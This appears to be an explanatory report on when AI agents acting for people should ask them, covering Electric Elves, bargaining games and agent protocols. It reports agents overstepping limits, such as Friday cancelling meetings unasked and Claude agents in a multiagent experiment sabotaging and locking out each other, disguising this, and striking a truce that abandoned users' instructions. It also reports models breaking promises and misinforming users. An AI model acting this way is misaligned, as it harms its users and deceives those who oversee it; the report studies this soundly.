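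### Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the best-documented attempt to let agents decide when to ask their users. Ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used the system, Electric Elves, heavily from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could postpone a meeting if its user was late, volunteer the user for a presentation or order lunch. It contacted people through their workstations, handheld computers and phones.

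When a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it could decide such cases alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. But it waited indefinitely for each reply, so colleagues sat in meetings while an absent person's agent waited for an answer.

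The researchers added a time limit. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday made the decision. This worked better at first, but once the system ran around the clock, it failed in new ways:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director after drawing too broad a lesson from earlier examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
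- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The time limit was the same for every question, wherever the user was. On average, users replied in five minutes at their workstations and in an hour on a handheld, and took two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a user who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so in any minute, as Scerri and colleagues assumed, 63% of replies at a workstation arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those on a handheld do. Most of the time, Friday asked a question and then made the decision itself before the user replied.

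The solution was for Friday to plan a sequence of steps in advance. It could ask, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and eventually decide. It chose among sequences by weighing how good each decision-maker's choice would probably be against the harm of keeping everyone waiting.

A small calculation shows why postponing helps. Suppose Friday, deciding alone, would be wrong 30% of the time, and that the penalty is 30 for a mistake and 3 for moving the meeting by an hour. In the two right-hand columns, Friday first asks and waits five minutes.

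| Average time to reply | Expected loss if Friday then decides | Expected loss if Friday then postpones and waits an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 hour | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 days | 9.0 | 11.8 |

Postponing saves the most in the middle row. In the top row, the user will probably reply soon anyway, and in the bottom row, an extra hour makes almost no difference. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. They also proved that no single number of postponements is best in every situation.

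Friday should stop waiting for the user once the expected harm from further delay exceeds the benefit of getting the user's decision instead of its own. If each minute of delay does the same harm and the chance of a reply never changes, that point may never come, because the comparison is the same every minute. In a meeting it does come, because people become more annoyed the longer they wait.

The researchers implemented this with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the results of each step are uncertain. For every meeting, Friday kept track of 2,800 possible situations, which differed in the time, the user's location and any reply. One plan was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. The design allowed at most three postponements, so a meeting could no longer be moved 50 times, as one had been before.

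Users wanted some control over these plans, so the researchers let them add rules that Friday could never break. Some people banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them when they knew they would answer, such as when they were in their office at meeting time.

Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues say the agents' decisions were consistently sensible after the redesign. The users included the people who built the system, so they were probably more forgiving than most.

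Electric Elves also served a team. Friday treated colleagues' wasted time as a harm because everyone in the group wanted the meeting to go well. Ben's agent works only for Ben, so it has less reason to consider how long Ana waits, unless she might give up. Whether to ask Ben or Ana is a separate problem. But even when the two people are strangers, an agent should plan what to do if nobody answers before it sends a question.

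### What agents don't know about their principals

Friday mostly needed facts about one meeting. An agent that trades for somebody also needs to know that person's tastes, and a short interview reveals little about them. Anthropic measured this in *Project Swap* (2026), the book-swapping experiment mentioned earlier. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and agreed on swaps on a trading floor.

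The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with one their agent made after a five-minute chat. The two rankings put 61% of pairs in the same order, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would get 50%.

Under the ask-or-act rule, an agent that is right 61% of the time should check with its principal whenever the harm from choosing the wrong book would be more than about 13, if the burden of a question is 5 on the same scale. The agent probably doesn't need to ask about a free paperback, but it should ask about a used bicycle or a flat. The 61% is an average over all pairs, including books that the person liked almost equally, so agents may have done better where the difference mattered.

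Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. It also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to NDTV Profit, while more cooperative ones sometimes took a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one.

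This suggests that agents should ask the principal more about preferences than about bargaining tactics. Only the principal can say whether they would rather have a thriller or a biography, but they may know less than the agent about whether to hold out for a better offer.

The rule can't help an agent that sees no reason for doubt. The agent in Project Deal that bought a duplicate snowboard presumably never wondered whether its principal already had one. A routine question before any purchase, such as "Do you own anything like this?", would catch some of these mistakes even when the agent has no doubts.

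### What developers say about checking back

AI companies are still working out how often their agents should ask. In October 2026, NDTV Profit relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was consulting law firms about what it calls "negotiating norms", to understand how lawyers represent a client while still respecting fair outcomes. The company is considering how often agents should seek human guidance, and how they can judge whether another AI system is reliable without growing ever more suspicious of it. The report describes these as questions under discussion rather than rules in force. Anthropic declined to comment.

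Lawyers have a fairly clear rule on when to consult a client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer must pass it on promptly, unless the client has already said what would be acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to decide. This rule would transfer easily to agents, except that an agent may receive 50 offers in an afternoon, while a lawyer may receive only a handful in a case. Most principals would therefore have to authorise their agents in advance.

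Anthropic noted in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It asked Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as making its choices clear and reversible and continuing with other work while a question is open. But it also asked for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. This guidance is close to the ask-or-act rule but doesn't use numbers.

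OpenAI put more weight on agreeing on limits beforehand. The September 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, introduced a "scope of autonomy" for long tasks. The scope covers what the agent may try to achieve, which side effects are acceptable (such as how much it may spend), and when it must stop for approval. It also has a time limit, after which the agent must stop unless someone approves a new scope.

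An agent that bargains for a person needs both limits agreed in advance and its own judgement about whether asking that person is worthwhile. The limits can't cover every surprise, such as a buyer who suddenly wants delivery, and the agent's judgement is a weak safeguard against a persuasive opponent.

### Fixed triggers and judgement calls

Some decisions should not depend on the agent's confidence. Suppose the cautious seller's agent may not go below 125, and the buyer offers 120. If the agent is 99% sure that she would accept, it should take the offer under the ask-or-act rule. But then she could rely on the limit only while her agent doubted that she would accept less, and a clever buyer's agent could try to remove that doubt instead of raising its price. The limit defines what the agent is permitted to do, so the agent has to ask her or refuse.

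Another reason irreversible steps need a fixed trigger is that the agent may badly misjudge *L*, since it has the least experience of rare, serious harm. If it is 99% sure that sharing an address is harmless and puts the possible loss at 30, the expected loss is 0.3 and asking seems pointless. If the real loss could be 1,000, the expected loss is 10, twice the burden of asking.

| Situation | What the agent should do |
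|---|---|
| The best offer is outside the mandate | Ask or refuse, however sure it is |
| The buyer wants a home address | Ask, unless the seller has approved sharing it in this sale |
| The buyer wants delivery, which the seller never mentioned | Estimate whether the answer is worth the interruption |
| A meeting needs a slot that Ben can easily free again | Book it and tell him |
| An offer is within the mandate but could be better | Keep bargaining without asking |

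Ordinary software should enforce the first two rows, and the model can make the judgement calls. However, every fixed trigger takes up people's attention, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

A principal can use the same arithmetic to set a spending limit. Suppose 10% of an agent's purchases are mistakes, and each mistake wastes the whole price. At a price of 50, the expected loss is 5, the same as the cost of a question. The principal could let the agent buy anything below 50 without asking and require it to ask above that. According to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*, one participant in Project Deal set a much lower limit, letting the agent buy itself one gift for under 5 dollars. The agent chose 19 ping-pong balls without needing approval.

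## Which human is asked, and escalation as a bargaining move

Ben's agent can use the ask-or-act rule to decide whether to interrupt Ben with a question, but the rule doesn't cover cases where Ana is the better person to ask. *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots*, a tianpan.co post for software engineers, describes a customer's agent and a company's support agent that go back and forth eleven times about an invoice until the conversation stops, without a human on either side noticing. If one of the agents had called for help, it would still have had to decide whether to ask its own human, the other side's, or both.

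### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways of bringing a human into the bicycle sale with the two cautious mandates, 125 for the seller's agent and 120 for the buyer's. The fourth exists only inside an organisation.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who bears the attention cost | Who can block a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side asks its principal | That agent learns the answer and chooses what to pass on | One principal | That principal, or the other side's agent |
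| Both sides ask | Each agent learns its own principal's answer | Both principals | Either principal |
| The principals talk directly | Each hears the other's reasons and learns who the other is | Both principals, for longer | Either principal |
| A shared superior decides | The superior learns what both sides report | Mostly the superior | Neither side |

One-sided escalation takes the least attention, but it may reach the wrong person. If the seller has made up her mind about 125, asking her costs 5 and achieves nothing, even if the buyer would have agreed at once. It can also divide the work unevenly. According to tianpan.co, when only the company escalates, its employee ends up talking to a bot while the customer spends no time. The site recommends always calling in a human on both sides when a conversation stalls.

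The second interruption isn't always necessary, though. Suppose each principal has a 60% chance of giving way, and neither answer depends on the other.

| Whom the agents ask | Chance of a deal | Average attention cost | Average gain for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principal | 60% | 5 | 19 |
| Both at once | 84% | 10 | 23.6 |
| One, then the other if the first refuses | 84% | 7 | 26.6 |

Asking in turn does best here but takes longest, so two-sided escalation is better if, for example, somebody else is about to buy the bicycle.

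A conversation between the principals takes more of their time than a yes-or-no question, but it can change the deal. The seller might learn that the buyer needs the bicycle by Saturday and offer to deliver it. The buyer might also reveal that he would pay 140, which his agent would not have disclosed. Since direct contact reveals the principals' identities, an agent should arrange it only after both principals agree.

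A shared superior can end a dispute that either side would otherwise block. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each simulated researcher an agent and had the agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everybody. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every team size.

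In another of their tests, four users' agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. So part of what a superior contributes is an order of priority that somebody could write down in advance.

### Waiting for the other side to ask

Without a shared superior, one of the agents has to ask its own human. Suppose the agents in the bicycle sale will settle on a price of 120 if either one asks. Each side then gains 20, but the side that asks loses 5 of that gain to the interruption. Each pair of figures below gives the seller's gain, then the buyer's.

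| | Buyer's agent asks | Buyer's agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent asks | 15, 15 | 15, 20 |
| Seller's agent waits | 20, 15 | 0, 0 |

This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in 1985, in which everybody wants someone to step in but would rather it was someone else.

Let *q* be the probability that the other agent waits. An agent that asks gets 15 for its principal whatever the other does. An agent that waits gets 20 if the other asks, so on average it gets 20(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

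20(1 − *q*) = 15, which gives *q* = 0.25.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent waits with probability 0.25. In about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25), neither asks and the whole 40 is lost. In 56% of cases, both ask, which interrupts one more person than necessary. The pair gains 30 on average, compared with 35 if exactly one agent asked. They would also gain 30 if both always asked, so in this example tianpan.co's rule does no worse on average and always gets a decision.

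The calculation assumes that the agents choose once, at the same moment, and that both know the costs and gains. It also assumes that asking always works and that the price is the same whoever asks. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a principal who closes the gap between 125 and 120 alone also gives up the 5. If the calculation includes that loss, and assumes that the principals split the difference when both give way, each agent has more reason to wait for the other to ask. The same method then gives a 14% chance that neither agent asks.

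Letting the agents try again helps less than it might seem, because it makes waiting less risky. Suppose the price is still 120, the agents can choose again after every round in which neither asks, and all payoffs shrink by a tenth each time. Each agent then waits 77% of the time in each round, and on average they lose about one and a half rounds before one of them asks.

Each agent is less likely to ask when there are more agents. If the gains and costs stay the same, each of three agents waits half the time, and nobody asks in 12.5% of cases. With four agents, nobody asks in 16% of cases. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments support the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically don't find that larger groups end up without a volunteer more often.

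The problem may be bigger for AI agents. When Paliskara and colleagues increased their teams from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents had jobs of their own, so this wasn't a pure volunteer's dilemma, and the drop may have other explanations.

Sometimes asking a human is more trouble than the answer is worth to either side alone. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of neighbours who each think a scout troop is worth 8 hours of their time a week, when being scoutmaster takes 10. Nobody will do it alone, although the neighbours would gain as a group. A question about a cheap keyboard could easily be like this. The side that asks its human then needs compensation, perhaps a slightly better price.

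### Naming one side in advance

The dilemma also has equilibria in which players don't randomise. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, includes a three-player version and notes that exactly one player volunteers in these equilibria. Two agents therefore only need a way to pick which one volunteers.

One possible rule is that the agent that rejected the last offer asks its own human. If the seller's agent offers 125 and the buyer's agent refuses, the buyer's agent asks the buyer whether he would pay 125. The question is specific and interrupts only one person, and it is clear who is at fault if nobody asks. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls a procedure "diffusion-free" if it never leaves two parties responsible for the same outcome.

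But the rule penalizes an agent's side for rejecting an offer. Suppose the buyer's agent expects a price of 120 if it refuses and asks the buyer. The seller's agent can demand 124, because the extra 4 is less than the 5 the buyer would pay to avoid the interruption. An agent can also try to make the other side reject last. Just before the deadline, the seller's agent could demand 160, a price so high that the buyer's agent has to refuse.

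Requiring every offer to improve on the previous one would prevent the absurd demand but not the extra 4. Tossing a coin to decide which principal to ask would avoid both problems and share the interruptions evenly over time, but it might pick the one who has no room to compromise. If the agents deal with each other often, alternating between the principals has much the same effect.

Whichever rule they use, one agent can't see whether the other asked its human. A promise to ask may not be reliable either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models in games including a volunteer's dilemma and concludes that they easily break public promises out of self-interest. The default that applies when no answer arrives can give an agent a reason to ask. For example, if Ben's agent has to ask him, the meeting could stay on Tuesday, the day Ben wants to avoid, unless he answers by noon.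 Ana's agent would then benefit if Ben were too busy to answer, so the deadline should allow him a realistic time to reply.

### "I must ask my principal"

An agent that says it must check with its human may be telling the truth. It could also be stalling because the default outcome favours its side, or pretending it lacks the authority to agree so that the other side stops pushing for a better price.

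Schelling explained why limited authority can help a negotiator. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a company, but its agent has authority to pay at most 16,000, and the directors can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the seller must take 16,000 or lose the sale. An agent with authority to pay 20,000 would be easier to push to a higher price. The tactic fails if the seller has already made a binding commitment to take no less than 19,000.

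Principals can do the same to AI agents by setting a tight limit and forbidding escalation. Suppose the bicycle's buyer can bind his agent to pay no more than 105, and the seller can bind hers to accept no less than 135. If neither does, the agents agree on 120.

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits to 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| Seller commits to 135 | 35, 5 | 0, 0 |

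Whoever commits first, and can show it, gets 35. If neither knows what the other has done, each commits 75% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They lose the sale in 56% of cases, and each gains 8.75 on average instead of 20. Schelling recognised this danger in bargaining by letter, where both people may sign binding offers before either letter arrives.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in which bargainers lose something by backing down. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but there are also equilibria with delay. This is some reason to expect more trouble between strangers' agents than between colleagues' agents.

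A ban on questions also stops the agent from asking about unexpected opportunities, such as a buyer who would pay 25 extra for delivery. A principal could instead forbid only questions about the price. This preserves most of the commitment, although the counterparty can try to get around the ban by asking for a free lock instead of a lower price.

Being hard to reach helps whoever prefers things as they are. If Ana and Ben's meeting is already booked for Tuesday and Ben wants to move it to Thursday, Ana can keep it on Tuesday by not replying. Ben's agent can't tell whether she is avoiding the question or hasn't seen it.

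The other agent can respond sensibly without knowing which explanation is true. It can ask when the answer will come and let its own offer expire then. It should also insist that the agreement stay tentative until both principals consent, so that either can reopen it. Suppose instead that the agents agree on 120, subject only to the buyer's approval, and the seller's agent treats the seller as bound. The buyer can then reply that he will pay 115 or nothing, and the seller cannot reopen the deal.

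### Going over the agent's head

The counterparty may try to bypass the agent and contact its principal. Schelling described a similar move against a buyer who has bet a third party that he won't pay more than 16,000 dollars for a house. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Such a commitment only moves the negotiation to someone else, so it works best if that person is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. When an agent has a fixed mandate, that person is its principal, and a message such as "Your agent is about to lose you this sale" may persuade her to overrule the agent.

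Contacting the other person directly is sometimes useful. The man who came for Matt Robb's keyboard could have avoided the trip if he had been able to reach Robb instead of his agent. A direct message is also a check on an agent that never relays reasonable offers to the person it represents.

Escalation is more troubling when it is used as a threat. If the seller's agent counts an interruption to the seller as a loss of 5, the buyer's agent can demand a discount of up to 5 for not contacting her. Sending a message takes the buyer's agent almost no effort, so it can repeat the threat. Schelling remarked that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he can't find at home. The seller's agent can protect her similarly by queuing such messages for her to read when she likes, and by never lowering its price to prevent one.

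Lawyers have a stricter convention. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer generally may not discuss a case with someone who has their own lawyer in it, unless that lawyer agrees. The clients can still talk to each other. A marketplace could apply this rule to agents by letting the buyer, but not the buyer's agent, write directly to the seller.

### Proving a limit without revealing it

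Schelling observed that true claims are easier to prove than false ones. A firm can, for example, support a claim about its costs with audited accounts. An agent could similarly show a mandate signed by its principal. tianpan.co describes payment systems that already use signed mandates to show what a person has authorised, and access tokens that separately identify the customer and their agent. But if the buyer's agent shows that it may pay up to 120, the seller's agent has no reason to accept 115.

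It is safer to prove only that a particular offer is out of bounds. A marketplace that can read the mandate could confirm that 125 exceeds the agent's authority and disclose nothing else. Cryptography can do the same without anyone having to be trusted to read the mandate. The principal's software seals the limit in a signed code, like the hidden picks in the coin toss. The agent then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the sealed number is below 125 without revealing it.

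The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a related puzzle in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Solutions to it would let two agents compare mandates of 125 and 120 and learn only that the mandates don't overlap, so one of the agents has to ask a human. The agents should make very few such comparisons, because seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a whole-number limit between 1 and 128.

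A buyer who would pay 140 can still sign a mandate for 105, and his agent can then give valid proof of that limit. The proof would strengthen his position, since Schelling's tactic depends on the other side believing the limit. Proof therefore protects against agents that misstate their mandates, but not against principals who present a preference as a fixed limit. It may be more useful to verify whether the agent can consult its principal. A limit of 105 puts much less pressure on a seller who knows that the buyer can answer questions this evening.

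### Three agents and one codebase

Bargaining agents can refuse each other's offers, but they usually can't interfere with each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, published in August, in which agents could interfere. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine they shared, so they couldn't all succeed. None of the agents knew about the others at first, and they had enough control over the machine to shut each other out. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

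Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic recorded whether one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended in some way within two hours. In some of the runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent first locked out the others and later reversed this, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that the agents behaved well throughout.

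Requests for a human tended to come late. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in writing and asked a person to intervene. Anthropic doesn't say how often they asked. Any agent could have asked as soon as something began undoing its work, and a single question might have been enough. The agents seem to have kept fighting because they misread the situation, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma each agent holds back because it hopes another will ask.

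A truce could also be bad for the users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust expected its language to win and was careful not to look as if it had picked the measure for that reason. The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through a deal among the agents. A contest can be a reasonable way to settle such a dispute, but here the agents should have asked their users before agreeing to be bound by it.

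As in a dispute between strangers' agents, each agent in the experiment had its own instructions and no agreed procedure for handling a conflict. But the agent selling the bicycle can't lock the buyer's agent out of its computer, and the price can fall anywhere between 100 and 140, whereas the program could end up in only one language. A codebase also normally has an owner who could simply say which language to use.

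Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. But as the commentary points out, the researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents broad permissions, so the results can't show how often such conflicts happen. The agents were also all Claude models, whereas strangers' agents will often run on other models.

Group orders are closer to everyday use. In one test by Paliskara and colleagues, personal assistants for 4 to 16 people filled a shared food cart or arranged a booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view when completing the order in only 47% to 67% of runs, because a message could arrive after the agent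 had started to act.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams satisfied the request in 46% of reruns with no changes, 47% when only a lead agent could check out, and 73% when an agent could not check out until it had read its messages. Many of these apparent conflicts needed neither a superior nor a human. An agent should make sure it has read what the other side sent before it interrupts its principal about a dispute.

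## How an agent hands a decision to a human in practice

Suppose the buyer's agent offers 120 for the bicycle at ten in the evening, and the offer expires at six the next morning. The seller has gone to bed, and her agent may not go below 125, so it should ask her. It also has to keep the offer open until she answers, tell her what she needs to know, and check that the answer it acts on came from her.

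*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) formally defines this step for agents inside companies. Its Escalate operation takes the agent's current state, the decision's context and the authority that should decide, such as a human or a more authorised agent. It registers a request with that authority and suspends the agent until a reply arrives. The reply can be any of the architecture's six operations: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back. The seller could change the price to 122 (modify) or accept only once the buyer confirms he will collect on Saturday (defer). Plain approval isn't one of the six, although the human in Tallam's own example accepts or rejects a plan.

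Pause can have a time limit and Defer has a deadline, but Escalate has neither. An agent that followed Escalate's definition literally would wait for the seller indefinitely, as the first version of Friday did. Designers can add a deadline by combining the operations. Tallam tested only the software that applies the rules, so there is no evidence yet on how well people answer these requests.

### Stopping without losing the offer

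The agent's software first has to detect that the agent is about to commit the seller. It can easily block a command such as "accept offer", but an ordinary sentence like "120 works, see you on Saturday" may commit her too. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity systems for agents, describes a related weakness in Agent2Agent (A2A), a common format for messages between agents. An A2A message doesn't have to name the action the sender wants, so a rule that looks for named actions has nothing to check. A marketplace can avoid much of this problem by making only formal acceptances binding and telling both sides so.

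The agent then saves the state of the negotiation and stops before any step it can't undo. It has to stop in every conversation about the bicycle, or it might sell to somebody else while the seller is considering 120.

If an offer would expire before a person wakes, her agent should ask for an extension. Suppose she gets up at eight and takes an hour on average to reply, with the same chance of replying each minute until she does. She would reply in time in 63% of cases if the offer ended at nine, and in 98% if it ended at noon.

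An extension costs the buyer, who stays committed while the seller is free to look for a better price. Suppose she will take 120 unless somebody else offers 130 before noon, and there is a 20% chance of that. On average, the extension gains her 2 and costs the buyer 4, because he has a 20% chance of losing a deal that would gain him 20. To be fair to him, her agent should stop looking for other buyers until noon.

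The buyer might also withdraw early. In the English case *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), a seller promised to keep an offer open until Friday morning but sold the property to someone else on Thursday. The court held that the promise didn't bind him, because the first buyer had given nothing in return for it. A marketplace can write a stricter rule into its terms.

The buyer's agent needs to know about the delay, because it might take silence as a refusal and buy another bicycle. The seller's agent only needs to say, "I need approval and will answer by noon." If it adds that 120 is below its limit, it reveals part of its mandate.

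### What the seller needs to see

When she wakes up, the seller could find this message:

> The buyer has offered 120 for your bicycle and would collect it on Saturday. My last price was 125, the lowest you allowed, so I haven't accepted. You can accept 120, refuse it, or name another price. If you ask for more, he may drop out. His agent says 120 is its limit, but I can't check that. Nobody else has made an offer. The offer ends at noon today. If I haven't heard from you by 11.45, I'll let it lapse and you'll keep the bicycle. I've paused the search for other buyers until then.

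The price and collection day are exact, so it's clear what she would be approving. The message also separates what her agent knows from what the buyer's agent claims. The 15 minutes before noon leave time to send the acceptance.

An estimate of how likely the buyer is to pay 125 could help the seller more than a transcript of the haggling. She gains 20 by accepting 120 and 25 if he pays 125, so holding out makes sense only if the chance that he pays is above 80%. But her agent should give a figure only if its estimates are well calibrated.

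AGNTCY argues that a person approving an action needs to see both the goal they set and the specific action the agent wants to take. Its own system sends a notification that shows which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it wants to use. That may be enough to approve restarting a server, but it would leave out the bicycle's price. Even a complete message depends on the agent's honesty and accuracy, and agents sometimes misinform their users.

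### An answer the agent can rely on

The seller's answer should reach her agent through a channel separate from the chat with the buyer's agent, such as an app she is logged in to. Otherwise, the buyer's agent could write "The seller has approved 120" in the chat, and her agent might treat that as her approval.

The answer also has to refer to a particular offer. If the buyer's agent cuts its offer from 120 to 110 while she is reading, her "yes" mustn't count as accepting 110. Her agent can prevent this by attaching a hash of the exact terms to the question and accepting only an answer that carries the same hash.

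The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools and services. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends that a paused request carry the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. A service can then reject an answer that comes late, from the wrong person or for a different request. These checks don't stop somebody from submitting the same answer twice, so a service that takes payments needs to prevent that separately.

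A short expiry improves security, but someone who is asleep may miss the request. AGNTCY's approvals also expire quickly. For the bicycle, the request should stay valid as long as the offer does.

Before accepting, the seller's agent checks that the offer still stands. If the seller's answer arrives at 12.05, the agent should ask whether 120 is still available instead of sending an acceptance. If the buyer has dropped out, the agent shouldn't treat 120 as her new minimum for other buyers, since she approved only that sale.

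### What current protocols support

A2A lets one agent (the client) delegate a task to another (the server) without seeing the server's tools, memory or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). More than 150 organisations support A2A. The server can interrupt a task by marking it "input required" or "authorisation required".

A server uses the "input required" state to request something from the client's side. AG2's *Advanced*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes how the client's software puts the question to a person on its own side and continues with the reply. So if the seller's agent is the server, this state brings in the buyer. To ask the seller instead, her agent would have to leave the task marked "working" and explain the delay in text. By default, the client's call then stays open all night and may time out, so the buyer's agent should request an immediate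 response and check back later.

If a client receives "authorisation required" while working for another agent, it can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. But AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what that person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents can't assume that it covers later messages in the same task. A task's status also has no field for a deadline. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists only a state, a message and a timestamp.

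A marketplace that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could question the seller through her agent's app, using a feature called "elicitation". Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows simple forms with text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and lists of choices, which is enough for the seller to accept, refuse or name another price. For passwords and payment details, the marketplace has to send a web link instead, so that this information doesn't pass through the agent's software.

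The user can accept, decline or cancel, where cancelling means closing the form without choosing. This distinction is useful because a seller who dismisses the form hasn't refused the offer of 120. Apps should fill in any default values that the marketplace supplies, which needs care because a marketplace could nudge sellers by setting the default to "accept".

MCP became better suited to slow answers in July 2026. Until then, the original call stayed open while the user decided, according to *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026). Now the marketplace returns its question and ends the call, and the agent repeats its request later with the answer. The marketplace still can't assume that an answer will come.

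The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a buyer approved. It links a signed mandate for the purchase to another for the payment, and either side can use them as evidence in a dispute. According to a summary of version 0.2 by Eco, a payments company, if the buyer is present, his agent passes the terms to a "trusted surface", a screen outside the agent's control that displays them and collects his signature. This protects him against an agent that tells him the price is 120 but submits 125.

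If the buyer is away, his agent can use a mandate he signed earlier. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent picks a mandate whose conditions fit the merchant's signed checkout. A buyer who had signed for up to 120 would have to come back and sign again for 125. AP2 can secure the buyer's answer, but it leaves the negotiation over products and prices to other protocols.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lists Google, Shopify, Amazon and Walmart among its developers, handles purchases from businesses. In UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026), the business can mark a checkout "requires escalation" and supply a link where the buyer continues the purchase themselves. Shopify's version adds a message indicating whether the buyer has to provide information or review something.

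The message doesn't always contain enough information for the agent to brief the buyer. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer received a full order with totals and delivery details, but it was "ineligible for completion via API". The agent could send the buyer to the right page but couldn't tell him why.

UCP and AP2 also work together. According to UCP, the purchase mandate must contain the whole checkout, including the business's signature, so the buyer's side signs the exact terms the business offered. This solves the problem of an offer changing while somebody is reading it, at least in shops.

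### A message that calls both humans

None of these four protocols defines a message that means "I am calling my human, please call yours". A2A comes closest, because the server can ask for the client's human. But the server has no defined way to say that it is also asking its own, and the client has no state to set when it consults its human. MCP elicitation questions only the user on the client's side, and UCP's handoff involves only the buyer. The Agent Client Protocol (2026), which also has a feature for questioning users, has no such message either.

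An agent can tell another agent in ordinary language that it is referring a decision to a human, but the other agent's software then has no rule that makes it pause, hold its offer or call anyone. The widely used protocols appear to lack such a rule, though some company may have built a private version.

A2A allows extensions, so two developers could add a "please call your human" message without waiting for a new standard. Under A2A's rules, an agent has to treat extension data from outside as untrusted, and an extension can't bypass the agent's main security controls, so the other agent could refuse the request. The message would need at least the following parts.

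| Part of the message | In the bicycle sale |
|---|---|
| The negotiation and the exact offers | This bicycle, with the seller at 125 and the buyer at 120 |
| A question for each human | Would the seller take 120? Would the buyer pay 125? |
| A shared pause | Neither agent changes or withdraws its offer, or deals with anyone else |
| A shared deadline | Noon tomorrow, with the time zone |
| A result for every combination of answers | Two yeses: 122.50. One yes: the price that person accepted. Otherwise: no sale |
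| Signatures | Both agents sign the arrangement, and each human signs an answer |

The pause should start only when the other agent confirms it. But a confirmation can get lost, and sending more of them never makes both agents completely certain that they agree. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. The deadline limits the harm a lost message can do, because an agent that receives nothing further is free to act again at noon.

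If *d* is the deadline and the humans answer at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the agents resume at

min(*d*, max(*t*₁, *t*₂)).

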